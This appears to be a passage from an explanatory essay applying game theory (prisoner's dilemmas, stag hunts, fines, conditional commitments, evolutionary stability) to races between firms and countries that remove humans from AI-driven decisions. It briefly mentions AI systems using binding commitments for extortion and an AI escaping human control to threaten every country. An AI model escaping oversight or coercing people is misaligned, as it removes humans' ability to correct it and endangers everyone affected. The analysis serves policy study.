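In each round of the repeated version of the RAND model, two countries choose the baseline or the accelerated pace. With probability p, neither develops AGI and the race continues. Otherwise one country develops it, both receive the payoffs of the one-shot game, and play ends. The model applies to the lenders if a lender that automates might win the market so completely that its rival could no longer respond.

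Ignore for now anything the players earn before the race ends. A player that breaks ranks has a 1 − p chance that the race ends in that round, which gives it an expected payoff of T. If the race continues, both players accelerate and it expects P. Restraint holds if R is greater than (1 − p)T + pP, or

p > (T − R)/(T − P).

This is the earlier condition with p in place of δ. In the low-harm example, the race's chance of continuing each round must be above 58%, so even a perfectly patient player defects if the chance that someone wins in a given round is above 42%.

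Abraham and colleagues keep p the same whatever pace the countries choose. This assumption favors restraint, because accelerating should bring the end closer. Suppose the chance of continuing is 80% while both lenders restrain but 50% once one of them automates. Automating first then yields 6.2, the average of 7.4 and 5, compared with 6 from restraint.

The RAND model also lets the countries earn something in each round before the race ends. They get C each if both restrain and D each if both accelerate. A country that accelerates alone gets F. Restraint under grim trigger then holds if

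c + [p/(1 − p)](C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

The left side is what a player could lose by accelerating alone: the harm c, plus the difference in earnings over the p/(1 − p) further rounds that the players can expect. The right side is what the player could gain, which is one round's chance of winning the race early plus any extra earnings from being the only one to accelerate. The table applies this comparison to the low-harm example, with invented earnings.

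| Chance the race continues (p) | C | D | F | Value of restraint | Value of breaking ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6.2 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 7.7 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5.48 |
| 80% | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 13.48 |

In the second row, automating together earns less than restraining together, perhaps because the AI still makes expensive mistakes. These earnings are enough to sustain restraint in a race with a 50% chance of ending each round. Abraham and colleagues conclude that if C is greater than D, restraint can hold whenever the race is likely enough to continue.

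For the lenders, D could easily be greater than C, since an automated lender saves on salaries from the first day. In the last row, restraint would have held without any earnings during the race, but four expected rounds of savings make automating much more attractive. When D is greater than C, a longer race makes restraint harder to sustain.

Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose one pace and stick to it until the race ends. Without the threat of retaliation, restraint is worthwhile only if it brings enough benefit before the race ends. In the low-harm example, C must exceed F by more than 1.4 per round if p is 50%, or by more than 0.35 if p is 80%.

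How much repetition helps therefore depends on whether the race has a finish line. Askell and colleagues call the case for a finish line speculative and think AI companies may instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead, much as the lenders do. But they warn that very rapid progress would make the situation more like a one-shot game, even if no single breakthrough decided the race.

### How large a fine has to be

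A fine changes the payoffs directly, as the automation tax does in the layoff model, so it can work even if the lenders meet only once. If a regulator fines any lender that automates, whatever its rival does, T and P both fall by the expected fine, while R and S stay at 6 and 2.6.

| Expected fine | T | P | Game | Confidence in the rival needed to restrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.4 | 5 | Prisoner's dilemma | No amount is enough |
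| 1 | 6.4 | 4 | Prisoner's dilemma | No amount is enough |
| 1.5 | 5.9 | 3.5 | Stag hunt | 90% |
| 2 | 5.4 | 3 | Stag hunt | 40% |
| 2.5 | 4.9 | 2.5 | Harmony | None |

An expected fine above 1.4 removes the temptation to automate alone and turns the game into a stag hunt. Above 2.4, restraint is the dominant strategy. Between these two values, a small increase in the fine greatly reduces how much the lenders need to trust each other.

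The actual fine has to be larger if the regulator misses some breaches. With a 50% chance of detection, the two thresholds double to 2.8 and 4.8. With a 10% chance, they are 14 and 24, which may be more than the lender has. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that a company may take liability for catastrophes too lightly because it can't lose more than it owns. If the payoffs were money and a lender could pay no more than the 7.4 it earned, a fine could remove the temptation only if the chance of detection was above about 19%.

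Wrongful fines also weaken deterrence. Suppose the regulator fines half of the lenders that automate. It also fines a fifth of those whose officers really decide, because it mistakes their quick decisions for rubber-stamping. Automating then raises a lender's chance of a fine by only 30 percentage points, so the fine must exceed 4.7 instead of 2.8 to turn the game into a stag hunt.

Even a small fine can help if the lenders meet repeatedly. An expected fine of 0.7 per quarter leaves the one-shot game a prisoner's dilemma, but it halves the gain from defecting. The weight lenders must place on the future for grim trigger to sustain cooperation drops from 0.58 to 0.29.

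Askell and colleagues compare two schemes through which companies police themselves. Responsible Care covers the American chemical industry, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice among their operators. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose real penalties. Two schemes in such different industries can't show whether penalties explain the difference, but the comparison is consistent with the arithmetic, since a promise without a penalty leaves T at 7.4.

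### "We restrain if you do"

Suppose Lender A announces that it will keep its officers if Lender B keeps its own. In the high-harm example, this promise may be enough for both lenders to keep their officers. If B believes A, it does best to keep its officers, because it gets 6 instead of 4.4. A then has no reason to break its word.

The promise can still fail. A would want B to restrain even if A planned to automate, because A would then get 4.4 instead of 2. B therefore can't be sure of A's plans from the announcement alone. If both lenders make the same promise and each waits for the other to act on it, both can automate without breaking it.

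A can solve this by going first and visibly committing to keep its officers whatever B does. B's best reply is then to keep its own. In the low-harm example, the same commitment would be a mistake, because B would automate and get 7.4, leaving A with 2.6. Askell and colleagues note that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt, but the reverse isn't true.

Cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma requires promises that are conditional and binding. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes a proposal by Kalai and colleagues in which each player's commitment depends on the others' commitments. The lenders could use a contract that requires both to keep their officers but takes effect only if both sign. If B refuses, A can still automate and get 5, as it would have without the contract. If B signs, A gets 6 by signing and 5 by refusing.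 Neither lender risks anything by signing if a court can enforce the contract.

Computer programs could in theory do the same without a court. In Moshe Tennenholtz's idea of "program equilibrium", which *Conditional Recall* (2025) summarises, players commit to programs that can read each other's code before they act. Each lender could submit a program that chooses restraint if the other program is identical and automation otherwise. A lender that altered its program to exploit the other would trigger mutual automation and get 5 instead of 6. But *Conditional Recall* warns that such schemes can fail if players can't inspect all the code or can change it afterwards. The code also couldn't show whether officers read the applications they approve.

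A player can also make its promise believable by changing its own incentives or options. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not overpower them if AI gave it the means. It could send costly signals, which reveal a player's intentions or give it more to lose by breaking the promise, or it could remove the option altogether. A lender might send a costly signal by promising its officers large payments if it ever dismissed them. It might remove the option by giving an outside body control over a key the system needs to issue loans. Both examples assume that the officers who stay would continue to exercise judgement.

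Anyone who can make binding promises can also make binding threats. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI systems able to commit themselves could enable extortion and brinkmanship, and leave people unable to intervene when the stakes are high. If the lenders used software that nobody could stop to carry out grim trigger, they would be leaving it to a machine to decide whether humans should stay in charge, and one false alarm could automate both firms.

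Conditional promises also raise the question of who should act first. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms whose research adds to the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Each firm can stop its research but can't restart it. Past a certain level of risk, each prefers to stop if the other will. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have publicly expressed this preference. The model applies to human control if removing people from decisions keeps adding to a shared danger, and if a firm that holds back permanently stops adding to it.

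If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know the other is rational, neither goes beyond that level, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop too. If firms take long enough to notice that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster strikes can also be an equilibrium, because the firm that stops first would fall behind for too long before its rival responded.

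Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival might never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may stop at once or race to disaster, and faster detection can at first make matters worse. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for proof, so both may wait and neither stops. Stopping at once becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is even faster, which makes it safe enough to stop first.

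## Whether restraint can resist invasion by a few automated defectors

The lenders so far have worked out their best move from the payoffs. Real firms often skip the calculation and copy a competitor that seems to be doing well. Evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed for animals that don't calculate at all, covers this kind of behaviour. It starts with a population in which nearly everyone follows one practice, adds a few members that do something else, and works out which practice spreads. Here the population is a market in which almost every lender keeps its loan officers, and a few have dismissed theirs. (Researchers have also built evolutionary models of AI races, some of which Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, summarises.)

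### How a practice spreads

Among animals, a strategy spreads when those that use it have more offspring. Firms don't have offspring, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) notes that "evolution" can also mean changes in beliefs and norms. Automation could spread through a lending market in four ways. Restrained lenders might imitate an automated one; the automated lender might grow faster and open more branches; it might buy a restrained lender and dismiss its officers; or restrained lenders might fail and leave their customers to automated ones.

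Whether a lender fails depends on its own payoff, but whether other lenders copy it depends on how its payoff compares with theirs. Lenders may therefore copy a rival that is losing money if they are losing more themselves.

States rarely cease to exist, so selection among them works mainly through imitation. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (Konrad and Morath, 2013) suggests that a way of making decisions spreads when governments replace their own with that of a more successful government.

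*Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations* uses a common formula for imitation. One player compares its payoff with that of another player picked at random, and copies the other's strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is the other player's payoff minus its own, and β measures how much payoffs matter. If β is 0, the player tosses a coin. If β is very large, it nearly always copies whoever is doing better.

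### The two conditions for stability

John Maynard Smith introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) in 1972, and his 1973 article with George Price, "The Logic of Animal Conflict", made it widely known. Maynard Smith credited Price with the idea and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory*, wrote that he was "better at having ideas than at publishing them".

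A strategy is an ESS if, once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative can spread. In the lenders' game, restraint is an ESS if either of these conditions holds:

- R > T, so a lone automator does worse against restrained lenders than they do against each other.
- R = T and S > P, so a lone automator does equally well against restrained lenders, but restrained lenders do better against automators than automators do against each other.

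The second condition deals with ties. If the shared harm is exactly 2.4, T and R are both 6, so a lender that automates alone loses nothing and has no reason to go back. P is then 3.6 and S is 1.2, so if a second lender automates, the two automators do better against each other than a restrained lender does against either of them, and automation can spread. Mutual restraint is a Nash equilibrium here, since no lender gains by automating alone, but restraint is not an ESS. Every ESS is a Nash equilibrium when players use it against each other, but the reverse is not true.

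### Random meetings between two lenders

Suppose there are many lenders, and each competes with one other, picked at random, in each round. The harm from an automated lender reaches only the lender it meets. Let q be the share of lenders that have automated. The replicator equation, which the encyclopedia traces to Taylor and Jonker (1978) and to Zeeman (1979), describes how q changes. In its simplest form, it is

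dq/dt = q(1 − q) × (automators' average payoff − restrainers' average payoff).

Automation therefore spreads whenever automators do better on average, and it spreads fastest when both groups are large. The encyclopedia's version also divides by the population's average payoff, which changes the speed of the spread but not its direction.

| | Restrainers' average payoff | Automators' average payoff | Automators' advantage |
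|---|---|---|---|
| Low-harm example | 6 − 3.4q | 7.4 − 2.4q | 1.4 + q |
| High-harm example | 6 − 6.4q | 4.4 − 2.4q | 4q − 1.6 |

In the low-harm example, automating always has an advantage over restraint, so automators spread however few there are at first. If each group's share grows each round in proportion to its average payoff, automators go from 1% of the market to about half in 19 rounds and to 99% in 28. Their average payoff falls from nearly 7.4 to about 5 as they spread, but restrainers' payoffs fall faster.

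In the high-harm example, restraint is an ESS. Automators do worse than restrained lenders as long as they make up less than 40% of the market, so they die out. Above 40%, they do better and take over. This threshold corresponds to the 60% confidence required in the stag hunt, since a lender that meets rivals at random should be 60% confident of meeting a restrained one when 60% of lenders restrain. The threshold is therefore 1 − 2.4/c, where c is the shared harm, or 90% if the harm is 24.

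A 40% threshold protects well against lenders that automate one at a time, by mistake or as an experiment, but much less well against something that makes many lenders automate at once. If half of them bought their software from the same supplier, and an update turned off the human step by default, the market could cross the threshold before any lender had compared results.

A third outcome is possible if automated lenders are especially harmful to each other. Suppose that in the low-harm example two automated lenders each lose a further 4 when they meet, which lowers P from 5 to 1. Automators then do better than restrainers when automators are rare and worse when they are common. The population settles where the two do equally well, at 1.4/3, or about 47% automators. Every lender then averages 4.4, compared with 6 if they all kept their officers.

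Maynard Smith and Price analysed this kind of game as a contest over a resource between "hawks", which fight until they win or get hurt, and "doves", which retreat if attacked. Two doves share the resource. If it is worth 2 and an injury costs 4, a hawk gets 2 against a dove but averages −1 against another hawk, and the population settles at half hawks. Neither pure strategy is an ESS, but playing hawk half the time is. Similarly, a stable mix of 47% automation in the lending market could mean that 47% of lenders automate everything, or that every lender automates 47% of the time.

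Taylor and Jonker proved that, under a technical condition, an ESS is stable if the population changes continuously. If it changes in steps, the ESS may be unstable because the population can overshoot it. For example, if all the lenders reviewed their policies on the same day each year, too many might automate one year and too many might rehire officers the next.

### One race among ten lenders

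In a national market, each lender competes with all the others, and a panic that one lender causes can reach them all. Suppose ten lenders compete in a single race. The winner gets 10, each of the others gets 2, and all ten suffer a harm of 4 if any of them automates. An automator is four times as likely to win as a restrainer, as in the two-lender examples, where their chances were 80% and 20%. As before, applying this to human control assumes that the officers slow a lender down and prevent the harm.

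| Number of automated lenders | Payoff of each automator | Payoff of each restrainer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2.80 |
| 1 | 0.46 | −1.38 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −1.50 |
| 5 | −0.72 | −1.68 |
| 9 | −1.14 | −1.78 |
| 10 | −1.20 | – |

If all ten lenders refrain from automating, each has a 10% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 2.8. A lender that automates alone raises its chance to 4 in 13, or 31%, but it also suffers the harm, so its expected payoff falls to 0.46. Mutual restraint is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and a lender that understood the payoffs would not be the first to automate.

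But the first automator hurts its rivals more than itself. Their payoffs fall from 2.8 to −1.38, about 1.8 below the automator's. Under the imitation formula with β = 1, a restrainer that compared itself with the automator would copy it 86% of the time. If lenders had to close when their payoffs fell below zero, the nine restrained lenders would close and the automator would survive.

Lenders that calculate their payoffs would also follow. Once one lender has automated, the harm has happened, and each of the others can raise its payoff from −1.38 to 0 by automating too. The first automator would gain even more by bringing its officers back, if that ended the harm. But if the lenders reconsider one at a time in random order, the automator has only a 10% chance of going first. After a second lender automates, neither can end the harm alone, and the market moves towards a payoff of −1.2 for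 everyone.

Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the ESS to finite populations like this one. The original definition assumes an infinite population, where one member has no effect on the average payoff of the rest. In a finite population, a player can get ahead either by raising its own payoff or by lowering everyone else's. A strategy is stable in Schaffer's sense only if a lone player that abandons it does no better than the players that keep it. Restraint fails this test in the ten-lender race because the lone automated lender gets 0.46 while each of the others gets −1.38. Schaffer called behaviour that raises one's own payoff and lowers competitors' payoffs "spiteful", and showed that evolution produces more of it in smaller populations. An automated lender can be spiteful in this sense without intending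 to harm its rivals.

A year later, *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (Schaffer, 1989) applied the idea to firms. It showed that when firms have market power, those that don't maximise profit can outlast those that do. Economists had often followed Milton Friedman in assuming that competition leaves only firms that behave as if they maximise profit. A firm that gives up some profit becomes less likely to survive, but if it hurts its competitors more, it is still more likely to survive than they are. A small lender in a large market would not normally have that kind of power, but in the ten-lender race it does, because any lender can set off the panic, whatever its size.

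Konrad and Morath found a similar effect in a model of war. Two equally strong states can divide a resource peacefully or fight over it and suffer losses. A state that cares only about its own payoff accepts any share of at least one quarter. If states copy whichever state does best, the smallest acceptable share is one half with two states, one third with four, and 28% with ten. When there are few states, they reject peaceful offers that would leave them better off than fighting, because fighting also hurts the rival. The model applies to human control only if governments choose their AI policies by comparing themselves with rivals, and if automating hurts the rival more than it hurts the state that automates.

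This kind of reasoning faces a good objection. Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003), in *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests*, found that when players spend resources to improve their chances of winning a prize, evolutionarily stable players may together spend more than the prize is worth. Sano (2009), in *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests*, replied that the imitation behind such results is implausible because it can require players to act against their own interests. A lender that remembered earning 2.8 last year might also conclude that automating had been a mistake, however badly its rivals were doing. In the ten-lender race, this objection applies only to the first lender to automate, because following is in the others' interests. The first might have automated because it underrated the danger.

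### How the harm adds up

The ten-lender result is that automators do better than restrainers and that restrainers gain by copying them. The second part holds only if a second automated lender adds less than about 1.4 to the harm. The next table compares three assumptions about how each automated lender affects everyone in the market.

| Harm to every lender | Lone automator | Each of the nine restrainers | Gain to a second lender from automating |
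|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in total, however many automate | 0.46 | −1.38 | 1.38 |
| 4 for each automated lender | 0.46 | −1.38 | −2.62 |
| 0.4 for each automated lender | 4.06 | 2.22 | 0.98 |

In the second row, a lender that calculates would not follow the first automator, because a second automator would double the harm. A lender that imitates would follow, since the automator is still about 1.8 ahead, and if every lender did this, each would end up with −37.2. Sano's objection is strongest here, because each imitator makes itself worse off. In the third row, automating benefits even the first lender to do it, since that lender suffers only a tenth of the harm that ten automated lenders would cause. The lenders then face a prisoner's dilemma, because each would still end up with −1.2 if all automated.

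The automator's lead is the same in all three rows because the harm falls equally on everyone. Harm that fell only on the automator would protect restraint from imitation, but increasing the shared harm, even to 1,000, would not, as long as some lenders remained to imitate the automator. If an automated lender also lost 3 on its own bad loans, its payoff would be −2.54, which is worse than the restrainers' −1.38, so nobody would want to copy it. An expected fine of more than about 1.8 would have the same effect.

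The difference between an ESS and a Nash equilibrium usually shrinks as a population grows. *Nash equilibrium and evolutionary stability in large- and finite-population "playing the field" models* found that the two correspond in large populations and approximately in finite ones, if payoffs change smoothly enough. All-or-nothing harm does not meet that condition, because one automator lowers everyone's payoff by 4 however many lenders there are. With 100 lenders, the first automator's payoff would fall from 2.08 to −1.69, and the others' payoffs would fall to −1.92. Because the automator would lead by only 0.23, automation would spread more slowly through imitation, but it would still spread.

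### The one-third rule

Luck also matters in a finite population. A lender that is doing badly may still get copied once or twice, and in a small market that can be enough for its strategy to take over. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, 2004) studies a process in which one player at a time copies another, and successful players are more likely to be copied. If payoffs made no difference, a newcomer's strategy would have a 1 in N chance of eventually taking over a population of N. Selection favours the strategy if its chance is higher than that.

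Nowak and colleagues found a rule for games like the stag hunt, where each strategy does best against itself. In a large population where payoffs only weakly influence who copies whom, selection favours a lone newcomer when its invasion threshold is below one third, meaning that its strategy would do better than the established one once a third of the players used it.

In the high-harm example, the threshold for automation is 40%, so restraint passes this test in a large market. If the shared harm were 3 instead of 4, the threshold would be 20%. Restraint would still be an ESS by the original definition, but a lone automator would be more likely to take over than by chance alone. The difference can be very small, such as about 1.02% instead of 1% in a market of 100 lenders where payoffs have a weight of 0.001 in the copying process.

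For smaller populations, Nowak and colleagues count a strategy as stable only if a lone newcomer does worse than the others at the start and has less than a 1 in N chance of taking over, where N is the population size. If the high-harm lenders meet in pairs, whether restraint can resist invasion depends on how many lenders there are.

| Number of lenders | Lone automator does better at first | Selection favours its takeover |
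|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 to 19 | No | Yes |
| 21 or more | No | No |

There are ties at 5 lenders and at 20. With three lenders, the automator gets 4.4 from each meeting, while each restrained lender averages 2.8 because half its meetings are with the automator. With ten lenders, the restrained ones meet each other often enough to stay ahead at first, but if a few happened to copy the automator, automation could pass its threshold. Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues counted eight possible patterns of selection between two strategies in a finite population, compared with three in an infinite one, in *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations*. The same payoffs can produce several of these patterns at different population sizes.

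This is unfavorable to restraint among the developers of the most capable AI systems, because there are few of them. But the assumption that payoffs have a weak influence may not hold for these developers, since large losses usually affect what a company does.

### Conditional restrainers and drift

Repeated play can help restraint survive. A lender that plays tit-for-tat keeps its officers in the first quarter, then copies its rival's choice from the previous quarter. Suppose pairs of lenders play the low-harm example for ten quarters on average, without knowing when they will stop. The table shows the total payoff to the lender named in each row.

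| | Rival plays tit-for-tat | Rival always restrains | Rival always automates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 60 | 60 | 47.6 |
| **Always restrains** | 60 | 60 | 26 |
| **Always automates** | 52.4 | 74 | 50 |

A lone automator among tit-for-tat lenders gets 52.4 while they get 60 from each other, so automation does not spread. Tit-for-tat can even take over from automation. It does better than always automating once it makes up 24% of the market. That is below the one-third threshold in Nowak and colleagues' rule, so selection would favour a single tit-for-tat lender among automated ones, provided there were at least eight lenders and payoffs only weakly influenced which strategies spread. Very large markets are worse for tit-for-tat, because selection against a rare strategy has more time to work. These results assume lenders can tell whether a rival's officers really made last quarter's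 decisions.

However, tit-for-tat cannot keep out lenders that always restrain. In a market where nobody automates, both strategies get 60. They also do equally well against a lender that always restrains, so tit-for-tat fails the second condition for an ESS. The share of unconditional restrainers can then rise by chance, which biologists call drift. Lenders would not notice this change, because all of them would keep their officers every quarter.

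The difference appears when an automator arrives, because it gets 74 from each unconditional restrainer it meets. Once these make up more than about 35% of the market, the automator earns more than 60 on average and spreads. *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) found that finite populations can cycle from constant defection to tit-for-tat, then to unconditional cooperation and back to defection. *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (van Veelen, García and colleagues, 2012) allowed more complicated strategies, including any that a simple kind of computer program could follow, and found that repeated play on its own still led to endless oscillations instead of a high level of cooperation.

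Among lenders, the cost of checking whether a rival's officers are reading the files would probably reinforce drift. If checking cost 0.2 a quarter, a tit-for-tat lender would end up with 58 after ten quarters, while one that never checked would get 60. After several years without a breach, managers would have a good reason to cut the monitoring budget, so the market would become easier to invade the longer restraint lasted. An outside inspector with a permanent budget could prevent this.

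Some forgiveness towards rivals is still useful, because tit-for-tat handles mistakes badly. If one lender wrongly concludes that its rival has automated, it automates in response, and the two then take turns punishing each other. With occasional mistakes over a long period, two tit-for-tat lenders in the low-harm example would average only 5.25 per quarter, compared with 6 if both showed restraint and 5 if both automated.

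### When neighbours or chosen partners protect restraint

Restrained lenders do better if they mostly deal with each other. Suppose each lender meets one of its own kind with probability r, and otherwise meets a lender at random. In the low-harm example, a rare automator then gets 5r + 7.4(1 − r), which is less than the 6 that restrained lenders get if r is above 0.58. Grim trigger requires the same minimum weight on the future, because both thresholds equal (T − R)/(T − P).

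Sorting can happen by choice or by location. Lenders that share the risk of large loans could refuse to share them with any lender whose officers don't really decide. They would need a reliable signal to recognise each other, and automated lenders would want to imitate it. *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations* models this as a series of secret handshakes. Defectors eventually learn each handshake, and cooperators move on to a new one. If cooperating costs one player c and gives another b, cooperators can stay ahead when b/c is greater than (K + 1)/(K − 1), where K is the number of possible handshakes. The benefit must be more than twice the cost with three handshakes, but only more than 1.2 times the cost with eleven.

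Sorting by location works when players deal only with their neighbours, since cooperators then tend to form clusters. *Close spatial arrangement of mutants favors and disfavors fixation* describes a rule for this case, that selection favours cooperation if the benefit divided by the cost is greater than the average number of neighbours. The rule holds when payoffs have a weak influence and players replace those that drop out. If restraint cost a lender 1 and was worth 5 to a neighbour, it would meet the condition with four neighbours but not with six. In the low-harm example, restraint costs a lender 1.9 and is worth 2.9 to its rival, if we average over the rival's two moves. The ratio is about 1.5, which is too low even with two neighbours.

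Whether restraint survives also depends on how players change strategy. In a model by Nowak and Robert May, players sit on a grid, play their eight nearest neighbours, and then copy the most successful neighbour if it did better than they did. With the low-harm payoffs, a lone automator scores 59.2 and all its neighbours copy it. But along a straight border between a large restrained area and a large automated one, the restrainers don't switch, because an automator on the border scores 47.2 and a restrainer one row behind it scores 48. An automated area can still spread from its corners, where an automator has five restrained neighbours and scores 52.

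*Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* describes how mechanisms such as repetition, reputation and clustering can change the effective payoffs enough to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, chicken or harmony game, though some can also make a dilemma worse.

People may not behave as the clustering models assume. *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties* (Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi, 2019) reports that experiments with people seem to confirm the rule about benefits, costs and neighbours, but that participants did not imitate their more successful neighbours. Imitation also makes less sense when each player deals with different people, since a neighbour may be doing well only because its own neighbours are easy to exploit. The participants were individuals, however, and firms that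 hire consultants to study their competitors might imitate more.

Clustering and choice of partners protect restraint only if lenders can escape the damage by staying away from automated lenders. In the ten-lender race they can't, because all ten compete for the same prize and the panic affects them all.

Competition between groups could still help restraint survive. *Five rules for the evolution of cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) lists group selection among the mechanisms that can support cooperation, along with kinship, reputation, repeated play and networks. Suppose several countries each have ten lenders, and a panic in one country doesn't spread to the others. A country whose lenders all restrain earns 28 in total, and one whose lenders have all automated loses 12. If savers moved their money to the sounder country, or other governments copied its rules, restraint could spread between countries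 even though automation spreads within each one. This depends on the harm staying inside the country that caused it. If an AI system escaped human control and threatened every country, no restrained country would be left unharmed for the others to copy.

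## A simulated AI race, and how people and language models play it

The ten-lender race lasted one round, and its harm fell on everyone. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race that takes many rounds, in which a player that cuts corners risks its own ruin. We can turn this race from a deadlock into a prisoner's dilemma and then into a stag hunt by changing only the size of that risk. People and language models have since played versions of this race, so we can also compare the theory with behaviour.

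### The race

Two developers compete to be the first to dominate some field with AI. Four quantities describe the race:

- W is the number of development steps needed to finish.
- B is the prize for finishing first. Players that finish together share it.
- s is the speed of an unsafe player. A safe player completes one step per round and an unsafe player completes s steps, so the unsafe player finishes in W/s rounds.
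- p is the chance that a player that is always unsafe suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned.

Players also earn a little in each round from the products they already have, and taking precautions lowers the payoffs of safe players. Each player is always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means that it plays tit-for-tat. In a population of 100, players copy the strategies of those that do better, using the same formula as the imitating lenders.

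This model also weighs safety against speed, so to apply it to human control we have to assume that loan officers slow down every step of the race and that a lender without them could suffer a setback large enough to ruin it. Unlike the shared harm c, this setback affects only the lender that automates.

### From deadlock to stag hunt

In a short race, the prize is worth so much more than the earnings along the way that we can ignore those earnings. Han and colleagues measure success by the average payoff per round, so a prize counts for s times as much if a player wins it s times as fast. Leaving out a division by W that affects every payoff equally, the payoffs are:

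- R = B/2, because two safe players finish together and share the prize.
- T = (1 − p)sB, because a lone unsafe player wins the whole prize unless it has a setback.
- P = (1 − p)sB/2, because two unsafe players share the prize, and each may have a setback.
- S = 0, because a lone safe player always loses.

Comparing them gives three thresholds:

- R is greater than P, so both players prefer mutual safety to mutual unsafe play, if p > 1 − 1/s.
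- R is greater than T, so neither player gains by cutting corners alone, if p > 1 − 1/(2s).
- R + S is greater than T + P, so safe play is risk-dominant, if p > 1 − 1/(3s).

Han and colleagues derive the thresholds 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s). From the same payoffs, we derived a third, 1 − 1/(2s), at which mutual safety becomes a Nash equilibrium. If unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast (s = 1.5), the thresholds are 33% for 1 − 1/s, 67% for 1 − 1/(2s) and 78% for 1 − 1/(3s). The table shows one example from each of the four ranges between and beyond these thresholds, with a prize of 100.

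| Setback risk | R | T | P | S | Game | Confidence in the rival needed to play safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 120 | 60 | 0 | Deadlock | No amount is enough |
| 50% | 50 | 75 | 37.5 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | No amount is enough |
| 70% | 50 | 45 | 22.5 | 0 | Stag hunt that favours unsafe play | 82% |
| 90% | 50 | 15 | 7.5 | 0 | Stag hunt that favours safe play | 18% |

A higher risk of a setback removes greed, the incentive to play unsafe against a safe player, but it doesn't remove fear, the incentive to play unsafe against an unsafe one. A safe player gets nothing against an unsafe player, so playing unsafe is better even with only a 10% chance of keeping half the prize. The short race therefore can't become a harmony game unless setbacks are certain.

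Han and colleagues recommend regulation in the range between 33% and 78%, which they call the "dilemma zone". There, the players would do better if all of them were safe, but unsafe play tends to spread through the population. They call the range below 33% the "innovation zone" and think regulation there would hold back progress that benefits the players. In the "compliance zone", above 78%, players learn to be safe without regulation.

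The dilemma zone contains two games that need different remedies. At a risk of 50%, a promise to keep the loan officers must be backed by a penalty, while at 70% a good inspection system might be enough.

A greater speed advantage raises all three thresholds. If unsafe players were three times as fast as safe ones, the thresholds would be 67%, 83% and 89%. A 70% risk would then produce a prisoner's dilemma instead of a stag hunt. This is one reason Han and colleagues think controlling the speed of development matters most in a short race.

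Conditional safety doesn't help in a short race. A player that starts safe and then copies an unsafe rival falls behind in the first round and never catches up, because both then move at the same speed. Its retaliation reduces the rival's earnings during the race, but the rival still wins the prize.

### Assumptions behind the thresholds

The deadlock depends on counting payoffs per round. If the players cared only about their total payoff, speed would help them win but would not make the prize more valuable. The thresholds would then be 0, 50% and 67%, so any risk would make mutual unsafe play worse for both players than mutual safe play. Counting per round makes sense if winning brings income from that day on, or if the winner moves on to another race, but less so if the prize is lasting control of a market and a few months' delay hardly matters.

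The model also assumes that nobody collects the prize when an unsafe winner fails. But in the lending market, a bankrupt lender's customers would probably go to its rival. If a surviving rival always collected the whole prize, then with s = 1.5, safe play would be the better reply to an unsafe rival at risks above about 54%. A lender could then keep its officers and wait for the other to fail.

In one extension, a setback also destroys some or all of the safe rival's payoff. The short-race thresholds stay the same, because a safe player that has lost the race has almost no payoff left to lose. But payoffs in this model can't fall below zero. If a disaster could leave both players far below zero, as the shared harm can in the high-harm example, cutting corners alone would stop being worthwhile at a lower risk.

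"Better" here means better for the players. When Han and colleagues advise against regulation in the innovation zone, they compare developers' average payoffs and leave out anyone else a failure might hurt, such as a borrower whom an AI system wrongly rejects.

### More players

Han and colleagues also let N players race at once. When the risk is above 1 − 1/s, it is still better for everyone to play safe than for everyone to play unsafe, but the risk needed for safe play to prevail rises to 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. The payoffs also imply that no player gains by being the only one to cut corners when the risk is above 1 − 1/(N × s). The table uses s = 1.5.

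| Number of players | All prefer mutual safety above | Nobody gains by cutting corners alone above | Safe play is favoured above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| 3 | 33% | 78% | 88% |
| 5 | 33% | 87% | 94% |
| 10 | 33% | 93% | 98% |

If all ten players play safe, each can expect only a tenth of the prize, but a player who alone cuts corners can win all of it. Adding players therefore makes cutting corners more tempting, and also makes it more likely that at least one player will do so. At a risk of 90%, the model favours safe play among two or three players but unsafe play among five.

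### Long races

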